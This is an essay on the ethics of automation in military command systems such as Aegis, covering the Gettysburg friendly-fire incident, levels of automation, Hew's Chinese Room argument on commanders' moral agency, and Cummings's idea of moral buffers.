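# Design features that should never be built into military command systems, and the ethics of automation in combat

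## What a command system does, and where a person's judgement enters

A military command system consists of the people, sensors, displays and software through which a commander sees a battle and gives orders. On a warship, its hub is the combat information centre, a room of consoles where officers and sailors watch the sea and sky on screens and direct the ship's weapons. Some of the software is decision support, which sorts, scores or recommends but formally leaves the decision to a person. Other software acts without waiting for a person to decide.

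Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether some designs damage the moral judgement of the people who use them, and whether builders should leave certain features out. The dispute is older than current artificial intelligence. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on AI in warfare, names weapons that the United States has fielded for decades: the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air-defence system. Each can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot.

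Soldiers call the steps that lead to a shot the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists steps that engineers can automate, including acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking them and timing the shot. A crew may leave some of these steps to the system and do others itself, so it helps to follow a single case, an unidentified aircraft approaching an Aegis cruiser.

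### From radar echo to missile

A ship's radar picks up an echo at long range, then more echoes on later sweeps. Software compares the detections and, if they fit together, creates a track, which is a symbol and number representing one detected object, with its position, height, speed and heading. Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey described this process in 1994 in *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control*, when the displays were monochrome line drawings and a naval force might be watching more than a hundred aircraft at once. Ships also exchange tracks, so the symbol an officer sees may be based on another ship's radar.

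By now, software has attributed the echoes to one object and put that object on the screen, without anyone in the room considering either step. The second step can depend on what the Navy calls a doctrine, a standing rule that Aegis crews switch on and the software then applies by itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the drop-track doctrine, which removes tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for false ones, such as clutter from weather. Human judgement entered earlier, when someone wrote the criteria and someone switched the rule on, perhaps before this aircraft took off.

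Next, an operator or the software gives the track an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile. An operator can assign it manually from the track's location and speed, its electronic emissions and its response to IFF (Identification Friend or Foe, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically). Alternatively, the crew can activate an identification doctrine, and the software then assigns the identity from location, speed, course and IFF. Either way, an officer who comes to the track later starts with an identity already assigned.

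A missing IFF reply is hard to interpret because either a broken transponder or an enemy aircraft could be the cause. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns crews that the equipment may be at fault and tells them to get as many aircraft as possible to the contact. If time is short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." In giving that instruction, the Navy made a moral choice, in advance and for every crew, about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

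A person can make the decision to fire and still be acting on a false identification. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that both jets had been tagged "unknown" rather than "friendly". By the time the ship fired, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, its crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind that Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching that night. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off and sometimes showed outdated data, but the people on watch did not know it was faulty. The captain decided to fire, and investigators judged his decision wrong in light of all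 the information available to him.

Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. Navy officers told The War Zone that the IFF problem involved faulty software across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. The short public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command does not mention software, but lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" for the captain and poor cohesion in the carrier group. This one incident therefore raises the question of whether to blame the design or the people, though the two explanations could both be true.

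If the approaching aircraft stays "unknown", the crew must estimate how dangerous it is. Liebhaber and Feher reported in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002) on studies of how experienced Aegis personnel do this. They identified eighteen cues, of which a participant typically used six to thirteen. Participants gave the most weight to the aircraft's origin, its IFF response, intelligence reports, altitude, nearness to a commercial air lane and radar signature. They first guessed the type of aircraft, such as an airliner, and then checked the cues against that guess. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that anyone abandoned the guess when a cue did not fit. Participants accommodated the misfit, in about 36% of such cases by supplying an explanation or a hypothesis about the aircraft's intent.

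The same researchers then turned these habits into a program. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to an aircraft's threat rating, and 500 knots adds 1.8. The program's ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of seventeen experienced personnel, and fell within the range of variation among them. This is decent evidence that software can rate threats roughly as experts do, but it is no evidence that the ratings are right. The program was tested against the experts' own ratings, so reproducing an error they shared would have counted as a success.

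The final step is firing, which either a person or the system may do. In the manual procedure, the officer selects ("hooks") the track with a trackball and orders the engagement with a few button presses. Kahn and colleagues describe two automatic aids that Aegis has for this step. Under the Auto SM doctrine (SM is the Standard Missile), the system picks out threatening targets and notifies the crew, who engage by hand. Under Auto-Special, the system fires at whatever meets the set parameters, and the crew's role is to halt it if they see reason to. With Auto-Special on, the last human judgement may be the choice of parameters, which concerns a class of aircraft and is made before the particular aircraft appears.

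### The ten levels of automation

Engineers usually describe these arrangements with a scale that began underwater. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely operated vehicles when they drew up ten degrees of automation. The version in common use comes from a paper of 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. In paraphrase it runs:

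| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Sets out the full range of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
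| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Most of the moral argument concerns the middle levels of the table. Level 5 is *management by consent*, in which the machine acts only after a person approves. Level 6 is *management by exception*, in which the machine acts unless a person stops it within a set time, called the veto window. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, by the engineer Mary Cummings (2006), gives the window as ten seconds for the Patriot missile system, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

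Levels 5 and 6 could give the operator the same recommendation, on the same screen, with the same number of seconds to respond, but they differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator is confused, or busy on the radio, when the prompt appears, the system holds fire at level 5 (consent) but launches the missile at level 6 (exception). At level 7 the system reports the shot only after firing, so the operator can't veto it and can at best use the report to help prevent the next one.

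Auto SM belongs at about level 4, since the crew still carries out the engagement. Auto-Special is harder to place because the same software sits at level 6 if the crew has time to halt a launch and moves towards level 7 if it does not.

The 2000 paper refined the scale by dividing the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This matters for the aircraft in the example, because a captain who fires by hand at a track that software has assembled and labelled uses little automation in the last stage but a lot in the first two. Calling such a shot "manual" is true but omits the software's role in those earlier stages.

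The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the scale has a single dimension, so every gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. A surgical robot that lets a surgeon cut more precisely has a high degree of both automation and human control. Shneiderman notes that even Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The objection is valid but incomplete, as Shneiderman also groups defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers as devices that leave no time for a person to intervene. The scale remains useful for stating who must act and when, but it does not measure how well anyone is thinking. An officer who approves a shot after two seconds at level 5 may have exercised less judgement than one who has watched the same track for ten minutes at level 6.

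### What the law requires of an attacker

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires three judgements before an attack. *Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians.

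The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets this law, holds that only people can make these determinations. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* accepts that software may inform them and that good software could help commanders meet their duty to assess information from all available sources, but a technical indicator cannot replace a person's judgement.

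The aircraft example shows why. An operator or a program arrived at the label "hostile" from cues such as speed, course and a missing radio reply. Nobody can learn from the label alone how many civilians are aboard, what military gain destroying the aircraft would bring, or whether a warning call or a fighter sent to look would resolve the doubt. Judging proportionality means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and the radar does not measure either of them.

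The label on a track is almost enough to justify firing when it correctly identifies an anti-ship missile over open sea. No one is aboard, and few people would call the decision to destroy it difficult. The only legal question left is whether the track is in fact a missile, and this is the strongest case for letting a machine fire. The Gettysburg's captain believed he was facing such a missile, but it was an aircraft with two people aboard, who survived by ejecting.

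### Moral agency and automation bias

A person has moral agency if they can rightly be praised or blamed for an act. Philosophers commonly hold that this requires knowledge and control, meaning that the person could understand roughly what they were doing and could have done something else. An operator may lack that knowledge if the system shows a false track, or lack control if there is very little time to veto the system's action.

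Cummings raises a different worry, that operators may lose their sense of moral agency because the automation seems to be in charge. That sense can be mistaken. An operator may feel like a bystander and still deserve blame, or feel guilty about an outcome that no one in that position could have prevented. A claim that a design destroys moral agency therefore needs different evidence from a claim that it weakens the operator's sense of it.

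Automation bias is a more ordinary failure, in which a person relies on a machine too much and so follows its wrong advice or misses what it fails to report. Kahn and colleagues call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. An officer makes an error of commission by firing on a track because the system has wrongly marked it hostile, despite having evidence to the contrary. The Gettysburg investigation describes something close to an error of omission. It partly blamed the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working. Relying on a system is not in itself bias, though. When the system is dependable and there is no time to check, following its advice may be the most responsible thing an operator can do.

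### The features under suspicion

Critics of command systems object to three kinds of features. The first is the automatic function, which does part of the work without anyone deciding the particular case. Auto-Special is the clearest example. An identification doctrine is another, and it may matter more often because every later decision about a track builds on its identification.

Another is the forced choice, which leaves out options a person would need to exercise judgement, such as waiting or checking. A prompt that offers only "approve" and "reject" for a proposed strike is an example. Arthur Holland Michel, whose study prompted the ICRC's observations, describes how this can happen unintentionally. A program merges several analyses that people used to make separately, and the user can only accept or refuse the result, in effect deciding whether to trust the program.

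Displays are the third kind of feature. On the ships that Dennehy and colleagues described, the map showed where an aircraft was but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find out, an officer had to select its track, read its altitude as a number, and compare that with later readings, while also dealing with other aircraft. Cummings lists this type of display as one of the causes of the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Dennehy and colleagues proposed a three-dimensional display in which the aircraft's symbol tilts up or down. They also warned that an officer who lacks the altitude may guess one that fits the situation, and may hold to that guess even after the true figure appears. Displays also affect the other two kinds of feature. As Puscas (2022) points out in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an operator also uses the interface to monitor an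 autonomous weapon and override it, so a veto is of little use if the screen doesn't show the operator the reason to use it.

Writers disagree about whether any of these features is wrong in itself. Some hold that certain designs undermine judgement however good the crew is. Others reply that the Army and the Navy have used very similar automation under very different rules, and that the rules and the training deserve most of the attention. Still others think that automation, even in the decision to fire, could make combat less cruel.

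## The view that a command system can take away a commander's moral agency

Hew (2017) argues in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* that some command system designs leave a commander unable to deserve praise or blame. Patrick Hew, who works in the science and technology arm of Australia's defence department, first published the paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2016. Hew observes that earlier studies of military accidents mostly judged a design by its results, so whatever led to a bad outcome counted as wrong. Hew instead asks whether the commander was thinking about what the symbols on the screen meant, a test that a system could fail even when nobody gets hurt.

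The argument starts from a thought experiment about computers.

### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against "strong AI", his term for the view that a computer running the right program would literally understand things. His examples were programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, such a program could answer that the man had not eaten it, although the story didn't say so.

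Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing he can't read. He has an English rulebook that lists which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in, identifying them all by shape. With good enough rules, his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know what any of them mean. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Philosophers call this the gap between syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their form, and semantics, what the symbols mean.

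The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists many replies to Searle, and philosophers still disagree about them. Hew accepts Searle's result without trying to settle that dispute, and asks whether an officer at a console could end up in the same position as the man in the room.

### From the room to the ship

Hew replaces the man with a commander, the Chinese characters with the symbols on a battle display, and the output slot with the system's control panel. The commander's staff are also in the room. Hew's example of a rule is "If ⌂ moves inside the circle, then set flag to true". A person could apply this rule correctly without ever thinking about the flying object that the symbol represents. Commanders do not consult a rulebook while fighting, but Hew holds that applying memorised rules by rote is equivalent, and that applying them out of habit is an even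 clearer case.

The argument then has four steps:

1. The man in the room, working as a computer does, lacks a mind.
2. A commander who handles battle symbols purely by rule and form is doing what the man does, and so lacks a mind in the same sense.
3. Moral agency requires more than having a mind.
4. Such a commander is therefore not a moral agent, and a system that causes a commander to work this way undermines the commander's moral agency.

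Hew adds that anyone who credits the man in the room with moral agency must also credit mousetraps, thermostats and toilet-tank valves with it, since they too turn inputs into outputs mindlessly.

The opening step claims more than Searle showed. The man in Searle's room has a mind. He reads English, understands the rules and follows them on purpose, and he lacks only knowledge of what the Chinese is about. Searle put a man there because a man can understand things, which makes it easy to see that the program adds nothing to his understanding.

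One of Searle's variations on his thought experiment can repair the argument, and it fits a warship better than the original. Some critics had proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and motors. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know either of these things. If an arm struck a passer-by, Searle would have caused the blow, but few people would blame him, because he could not have known that he was moving an arm.

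In this version, the man escapes blame because he does not know what he is doing, and we need not deny that he has a mind. The repaired argument is less startling than Hew's and much harder to reject, since most people already accept that blame requires this kind of knowledge. It also reaches a narrower conclusion, that a commander in this state is not responsible for the particular act but remains a moral agent in everything else.

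### What the commander must be able to know

Hew sets two conditions that a commander must meet to be a moral agent. The first, here called the meaning condition, is that the commander must handle information at the level of meaning, thinking about the aircraft and not just its symbol. The second, here called the checking condition, is that the commander must be able to find out whether the symbols are true and whether a command on the panel will have the effect it appears to have. Hew does not present the checking condition as a deduction from the Chinese Room. A commander who fails it may read the screen as easily as plain English but have no means of verifying what it shows.

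The checking condition matters because a radar display shows what an algorithm has inferred. Hew distinguishes *extended human sensors* from *object-inferencing sensors*. An extended human sensor carries a person's own senses to another place, as a video camera does when it shows roughly what someone standing there would see. An object-inferencing sensor measures something and then applies an algorithm to infer that an object exists. Radar infers an object when the energy it receives back is sufficiently concentrated in space, time and frequency, and the screen shows a symbol for that inference. Software can turn an extended human sensor into an object-inferencing one, as when a digital camera draws a box around an area it has classified as a face.

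A viewer can see when a picture is blurred, but a symbol may look equally crisp whether the inference behind it was good or bad. Hew therefore requires that the commander be able to confirm that the sensor works and that the crew is using it in a way that gives correct results.

The meaning condition is harder to apply. Hew at first suspected that a ship's command centre might cause a whole team to work like the man in the room, but concluded that diagnosing this would mean solving the problem of other minds, or how anyone can know what another person is thinking. Hew settled on the more modest hypothesis that meaning gets lost when people and machines pass information to one another.

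Suppose an officer wants to know what the aircraft coming towards the ship is doing, and asks about it by its track number. Hew calls this a *down conversion*, from meaning to symbol. Whoever answers must make the *up conversion*, from the number back to the aircraft the officer had in mind. If that person just types in the number, and the system has since reassigned it to another aircraft, the console will return accurate data about the wrong one. Programmers call this fault a dangling pointer, a reference that still works but no longer leads to the right thing. Hew argues that such an exchange probably misled the crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

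Hew's conditions rule out two designs: object-inferencing sensors whose working the commander cannot check, and exchanges that strip out meaning and do not restore it. The fault is the missing check or the missing up conversion, not the use of radar or track numbers, which a modern warship could hardly fight without. A missing check is far easier to establish, because an inspector can see whether a console has a test for the radar but cannot see whether an officer had an aircraft in mind or only a number.

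### Aristotle on compulsion and ignorance

Hew compares these conditions with Aristotle's account of responsibility in *Nicomachean Ethics*, without claiming that Aristotle would have agreed. Aristotle held that people earn praise and blame for what they do voluntarily, and that compulsion and ignorance can make an act involuntary.

Aristotle calls an act compulsory when "the cause is in the external circumstances and the agent contributes nothing", as when a man is carried off by the wind. Hew reads the rulebook as the external cause. The man in the room wrote none of it, so the explanation of what he passes out of the room lies entirely outside him.

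This stretches Aristotle's account considerably. He also discusses sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. They would never do this in fair weather, but he considers the act closer to voluntary than involuntary because they move their own limbs and could choose not to. An officer who presses a firing key because a rule requires it is more like those sailors than the man carried off by the wind.

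Aristotle's account of ignorance supports Hew's argument much better. Aristotle excuses ignorance of particulars, such as what one is doing or to whom, and gives the example of Merope, who mistook her own son for an enemy. But he does not excuse people who could have avoided their ignorance. He notes that lawmakers doubled the penalties for drunken offenders because they could have stayed sober, and says careless people likewise could have taken care. Hew applies this to sensors, arguing that a commander who could have tested the radar but did not bother has chosen ignorance and is responsible for it, while one whose ship came without any means of testing it has made no such choice.

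The officers on watch aboard USS Gettysburg did not know that the ship's IFF equipment was faulty. By Hew's standard, their ignorance would excuse them only if they had no practical way to discover the fault.

### Denying agency without being able to affirm it

Hew argues that a commander who fails either condition is not a moral agent, but admits that nobody has shown that meeting both is enough to be one. Hew calls this a gap in normative ethics (the study of how people ought to act), which has ways to deny moral agency but none to affirm it. Engineers can therefore remove known faults from a system, but cannot certify that a commander who uses it is a moral agent. Hew proposes a "Moral View" of each system to keep track of such faults.

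Hew also leaves open who is responsible for a killing if the commander is not. The people who designed, authorised or built the system could be, but Hew knows of no established procedure for dividing responsibility among them. This gap matters because if bad sensors excuse captains and nobody else is blamed, a navy could protect its officers by buying worse equipment. Hew clearly wants the opposite, and suggests that for certain systems people should be able to state at any moment who is responsible for what the system does, which would require a procedure for dividing responsibility.

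### A commander who knows what the symbols mean

The most obvious objection is that commanders differ from the man in the room. He does not know that his symbols stand for anything, whereas officers have spent years learning that theirs stand for aircraft and ships. Officers can also refuse to follow a rule.

The philosopher Emma Rooksby raised a similar objection to an earlier argument by the computer ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven about civilian computer systems. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven warned that computers may stretch their users until "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". In a 1998 version, he called users "epistemically enslaved" if they depend on an expert system they cannot inspect, have to decide quickly, and cannot call on outside help. He concluded that such people have no choice but to believe the machine, and so are not morally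 responsible for disasters that its errors lead them to cause.

Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, replied that people can act on information without believing it. An air traffic controller sees a plane heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear. She may believe her eyes and still proceed as if the runway were clear, because the computer is right more often than she is. If this ends in disaster, she can argue that relying on the computer was reasonable, but not that she had no choice. Even a user who believes a false report usually has some choice about what to do next. Rooksby cites van den Hoven's case of French police officers who shot a driver dead after a computer wrongly reported the car as stolen. The officers may have had no reason to doubt the report, but they could still have chosen not to shoot.

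The same holds for a track labelled "hostile". The label may be false and the captain may have no way to check it, but if there is time, he can still send a warning or wait.

Hew has a partial answer to this objection. An officer can know that symbols stand for aircraft and still, late in a long watch, treat the next track number as just a number. Hew suggests only that such mindless handling may happen briefly and unintentionally, and Rooksby concedes that some users have no reasonable alternative to doing what the machine indicates. The objection still refutes the general picture of the commander as the man in Searle's Chinese room, but it leaves a more modest claim about lapses in particular exchanges, which is easier for a designer to act on.

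Hew also tends to equate following a rule with lacking agency. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) more usefully distinguishes following rules from exercising judgement. An officer who knowingly applies a standing rule without considering the case may be exercising very little judgement, but has still decided to apply the rule and can deserve blame for that decision.

### Understanding spread across a team

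A commander works with a team, and the team may understand what no single member does. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how Navy crews bring a large ship into port. He argued that a navigation team is a thinking system whose abilities differ from those of its members.

Searle faced a version of this objection called the systems reply, which holds that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole room does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The man would then be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Hew cannot use this answer, because a captain cannot memorise a crew, and because crew members, unlike the rulebook and the baskets of symbols, understand a good deal. The radar operator knows what clutter looks like, for example, and someone else may know the airline timetable.

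Hew's better reply is that the team's understanding may never reach the person who gives the order. The philosopher Jack Copeland, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a whole can understand something even if none of its parts does. Likewise, a team can understand something that one of its members, possibly the captain, does not. Down conversion is this kind of failure, since each person may understand their own piece while the meaning is lost between them.

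One could hold the team or the navy responsible instead of the captain. *AI and the future of IR*, an article on moral agency in world politics, treats formal organisations as well as individual people as having duties, but warns that blurring the distinction between kinds of agent erodes responsibility. A navy may well be to blame for a shooting, but that does not settle whether its captain is too.

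### Responsibility for accepting the system

Aristotle's example of the drunkard suggests another way to hold the commander responsible. The drunkard may not know what he is doing when he commits the offence, but he is to blame for getting drunk. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because it follows responsibility back from the act to an earlier choice. A captain who could not tell what the symbols meant when he fired might still be to blame for accepting the system, or for switching on a doctrine without learning how it worked.

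Van den Hoven developed this idea into a duty he called *meta-task responsibility*. Anyone who takes on a task must also ensure that conditions allow them to do it without causing harm. On this account, the officer who relies on a bad display has at best a partial excuse, because part of the job was to ensure that the display was fit for use.

Rooksby thinks this asks too much of individuals. Most users can't find a programming error, and even specialists miss those that appear only when someone connects two systems. A junior employee would also have to make sure that superiors supplied accurate information. Rooksby therefore places the duty on the organisation as a whole, which should assign particular people to do the checking and give them time for it.

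In a navy, responsibility will often trace back to people other than the captain. Captains do not normally choose their ship's combat system, so responsibility for a radar without a self-test would rest mainly with the people who specified and bought it. But captains have a say in which doctrines are active on a given night, and they can still be to blame for that choice.

Tracing responsibility back to earlier faults is compatible with Hew's argument that the captain lacked moral agency at the moment of firing. It also helps to explain who should answer for the firing instead, which Hew left out. But if everyone involved acted reasonably, there is no earlier fault to find, and Rooksby accepts that sharing out the duty may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster.

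### Checks made by other people

Taken literally, the checking condition would disqualify almost everyone. Rooksby notes that people depend on things they cannot verify, such as their mechanic's work and their own glasses, and nobody thinks this stops them being responsible for how they drive. A captain might reasonably leave checking the radar to engineers who have spent years testing it.

Hew largely agrees. If a crew uses a sensor in particular atmospheric conditions, Hew requires only that someone has already cleared that use through modelling, simulation or field trials. The commander needs good grounds for trusting the sensor, and other people's tests can provide those grounds.

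But trials of a type of equipment in the conditions tested cannot show that a particular set is working tonight. No earlier certificate could have revealed the Gettysburg's intermittent IFF fault to the watch. Testers ashore can therefore meet only part of the checking condition. Someone on board must be able to see whether the sensor is working now and whether conditions are still within the range tested.

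Machine learning further weakens the case for delegation. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) discusses systems so complex that neither users nor developers can see how an input leads to an output. Developers may retrain such a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. Users may not know what kinds of mistake to expect, which makes it hard to set limits that would prevent them. A captain who relied on the testers would be relying on people who could not fully explain the system either.

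### Trained intuition

Hew treats habit as the clearest case of mindlessness, but experts in many fields act well without stopping to reason. Aristotle counted acts done on the spur of the moment as voluntary but not chosen, and he thought good character consisted largely of good habits. An experienced officer who senses at once that something is wrong about a contact may grasp its meaning better than a novice who works through a checklist.

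Wood and Rebera state this objection most fully. They argue that a person of good judgement sees what a situation calls for and responds, and that no set of rules could capture that ability. Their example is the "naked soldier", an enemy whom a targeting system correctly identifies as a lawful target while he is bathing or enjoying the sun. A person might hesitate to shoot him, even if they had not been looking for a reason to hesitate.

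They also think people can apply this kind of perception to the machine itself. A good animal handler can't explain how an animal's brain works but notices small signs of what the animal is about to do. An operator could learn in much the same way where an opaque system is dependable and what it does near its limits. If they are right, a commander can use a system responsibly without understanding its inner workings.

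Hew can accept much of this, and cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein on how experienced decision-makers test a situation by trying to build a story around it. If they can't think of a plausible reason for a hostile aircraft to be there, they reject the idea that it is hostile, whatever the symbols indicate. In Hew's terms, they are working with meaning, even when they do it quickly. Hew wrongly treats habit as a sign that meaning is absent.

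Intuition also depends on having relevant information. The person who hesitates over the bathing soldier can see that he is bathing, but a track symbol would not show this. An officer's sensitivity to what matters is little help if the display has removed those details. The example therefore supports Hew's complaint about systems that strip out meaning.

Intuition can also be wrong. The Aegis personnel in Liebhaber and Feher's research were using skilled intuition in the job at issue here, and they explained away cues that did not fit their first guess. Such intuition would not reliably catch a false track.

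Wood and Rebera set strict limits of their own. They treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and overload, and hold that a commander should by default leave an opaque system switched off. The exception is a commander who expects to run out of judgement before making all the critical decisions, and who can't get enough relief from other people or from more predictable software. They suggest imagining a meter that shows a commander's remaining judgement, from 100 down to 0. A commander who delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish the day near 0, and one who finishes well above that delegated too much. No such meter exists, and a tired commander may be the worst judge of how tired they are. Wood and Rebera accept that some officers will judge themselves badly, and want those officers' superiors to make the decision instead. They also hold that no one should deploy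 a system without some minimum knowledge of how it works and what mistakes it might make, a requirement close to Hew's checking condition.

A different worry is that using the system may wear away the intuition this defence relies on. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach US Army officers, argue this in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They too start from Aristotle, who taught that people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires, by exercising it. An officer who regularly defers to a machine forms a habit of not deliberating. They think this can happen even if the machine's advice improves the results. They support the claim with philosophical argument and do not measure any loss of skill, so it remains a plausible prediction.

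Wood and Rebera answer that officers who delegate only as a last resort will keep getting practice. They concede that they have no sure remedy if the same task is always the first they delegate to the machine. On an Aegis ship, identifying aircraft could easily become that task, since a crew that leaves an identification doctrine switched on gets less practice at identifying them by hand.

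## The view that weapon displays can make killing feel like someone else's act

An officer may know exactly what a track represents, be fully able to check it, and still feel that the computer did the killing. Mary Cummings attributes this feeling to a *moral buffer*, an object or process, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that lets people distance themselves morally from what they do. She first wrote about the idea in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), which concerns weapons so autonomous that they need a person only when their goal has to change. She developed it two years later in the paper on automation and accountability.

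Cummings's argument is about what an operator feels, whereas Hew's was mainly about what a commander can know. Cummings is therefore making a psychological claim, which experiments and the experience of real crews can support or weaken.

### How a moral buffer forms

Physical distance is the simplest part of the account. When Cummings was writing, American forces had recently used missiles in Iraq that could hit a target more than 1,000 miles away, and an operator that far away sees none of the suffering. Cummings adds emotional distance, an idea borrowed from Dave Grossman, a retired US Army officer and psychologist. In *On Killing* (1995), Grossman argued that people find it easier to kill those they regard as less than human or morally inferior, and that seeing a target through a video screen or thermal sight can also make killing easier.

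A buffer can also form when people treat software as an agent or an authority. Cummings attributes this partly to what the researchers Sarter and Woods call *low observability*, which occurs when a system acts without human intervention and gives its operators little feedback. Because the operators can't see why the machine acts as it does, they begin to explain its behaviour as they would a person's. Airline pilots, for example, ask of their flight computers, "Why did it do that?" Cummings thinks people who see a computer this way may also hold it responsible, and cites interviews with twenty-nine computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

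This is weak support, because someone who blames the computer may blame its user just as much, and a pilot who asks why the computer did something may be asking because he feels responsible for the aircraft. Later researchers have measured more directly how responsible people feel when a machine advises them.

Cummings's clearest example of software as an authority is APACHE, a hospital scoring system that helps doctors judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. But its predictions are usually good, so overworked staff may come to follow them as a matter of course, and then feel that the computer made the decision to turn off life support. This buffer doesn't depend on distance, since the doctor may be standing beside the patient. It arises from the software's good record rather than from anyone's design, so a more accurate system might produce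 a stronger buffer.

In older weapon systems, a commander decided to fire and a subordinate pressed the button. Cummings expected that with newer missiles, which an operator can redirect in flight within minutes, the same person would do both. These operators would be highly trained and have the authority to refuse a launch. They could not honestly claim to have only followed orders, but they might be tempted to say they had only followed the computer's recommendation.

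The psychologist Albert Bandura had already described *moral disengagement*, in which people suspend their own self-censure to do something they would otherwise condemn. A soldier who calls villagers vermin to bring himself to shell them is disengaging. A planning program that lists the same village only as a grid reference creates a buffer before any soldier feels the need for an excuse. Cummings thinks such a buffer, which is part of the equipment or procedure rather than something a person does, can make disengagement easier. The distinction is useful to engineers, who can change a program far more easily than an officer's conscience.

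### The cartoon dog and points for strikes

Cummings's most concrete example is a screenshot of a program for planning missile missions, built on Microsoft Excel. Its likely user was a mid-career officer who could choose targets and commit ships, planes and weapons worth millions of dollars. The program's help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Cummings argues that the dog may add to the officer's detachment by letting the officer plan certain death through something so innocuous.

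One could defend the dog by saying that planners are under enough stress already, and a friendly interface at least doesn't add to it. Cummings replies that making the task seem more fun is the wrong way to reduce stress. Many people would agree that the dog is in poor taste, but Cummings reports no comparison of planners with and without it that would show whether it changes how they plan. The designers may have inherited it from Excel, which came with a choice of cartoon helpers in those years, including a dog.

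Removing the dog would not give the planner any more information. The spreadsheet would be the same, and the planner would still see how many people live near the target only if the spreadsheet included that number. If Cummings is right about emotional distance, the spreadsheet is probably a bigger buffer than the dog.

Awarding points for successful strikes makes combat more like a game than a cartoon-like display does. Ukraine has given its drone units points for strikes they confirm on video, and the units can exchange these points for equipment. Such a scheme could draw crews towards whichever targets earn the most. But it is a poor example of a moral buffer, because a unit must claim the strike as its own to get the points, and someone must watch the video of the result. Any moral harm from scoring probably comes from making killing feel like an achievement.

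### A battle without people in it

The charge of detachment became common once American crews were flying armed drones over Afghanistan and Iraq from bases in the United States. *Drone Personnel* (2017) quotes a well-known version by Royakkers and van Est, who wrote in 2010 that such crews are "morally disengaged from [their] destructive and lethal actions".

Royakkers and van Est recognized that operators found it stressful to watch killings on a screen and then drive home to dinner. Some people had proposed sparing them this stress by replacing the video with abstract images, which Royakkers and van Est called "photo shopping the war". The change would be technically easy because the scene already reaches the operator as digital data, but it would remove the human content that might make an operator hesitate. They imagined a further step in which an operator believes he is destroying figures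 in a computer game while actually killing people on the other side of the world.

Royakkers and van Est concluded that we cannot reasonably hold such operators responsible, because responsibility requires knowing what one is doing. This is right about an operator who has been tricked into thinking he is playing a game. He is like Searle inside the robot, who doesn't know that he is moving its arm. But Royakkers and van Est also applied the conclusion to operators whom the screen has merely desensitised, where it doesn't follow. Cummings quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram's remark that a bombardier can suppose his bombs will cause suffering and death, yet this knowledge is "divested of affect". The bombardier feels little, but he knows what he is doing, so we can still blame him.

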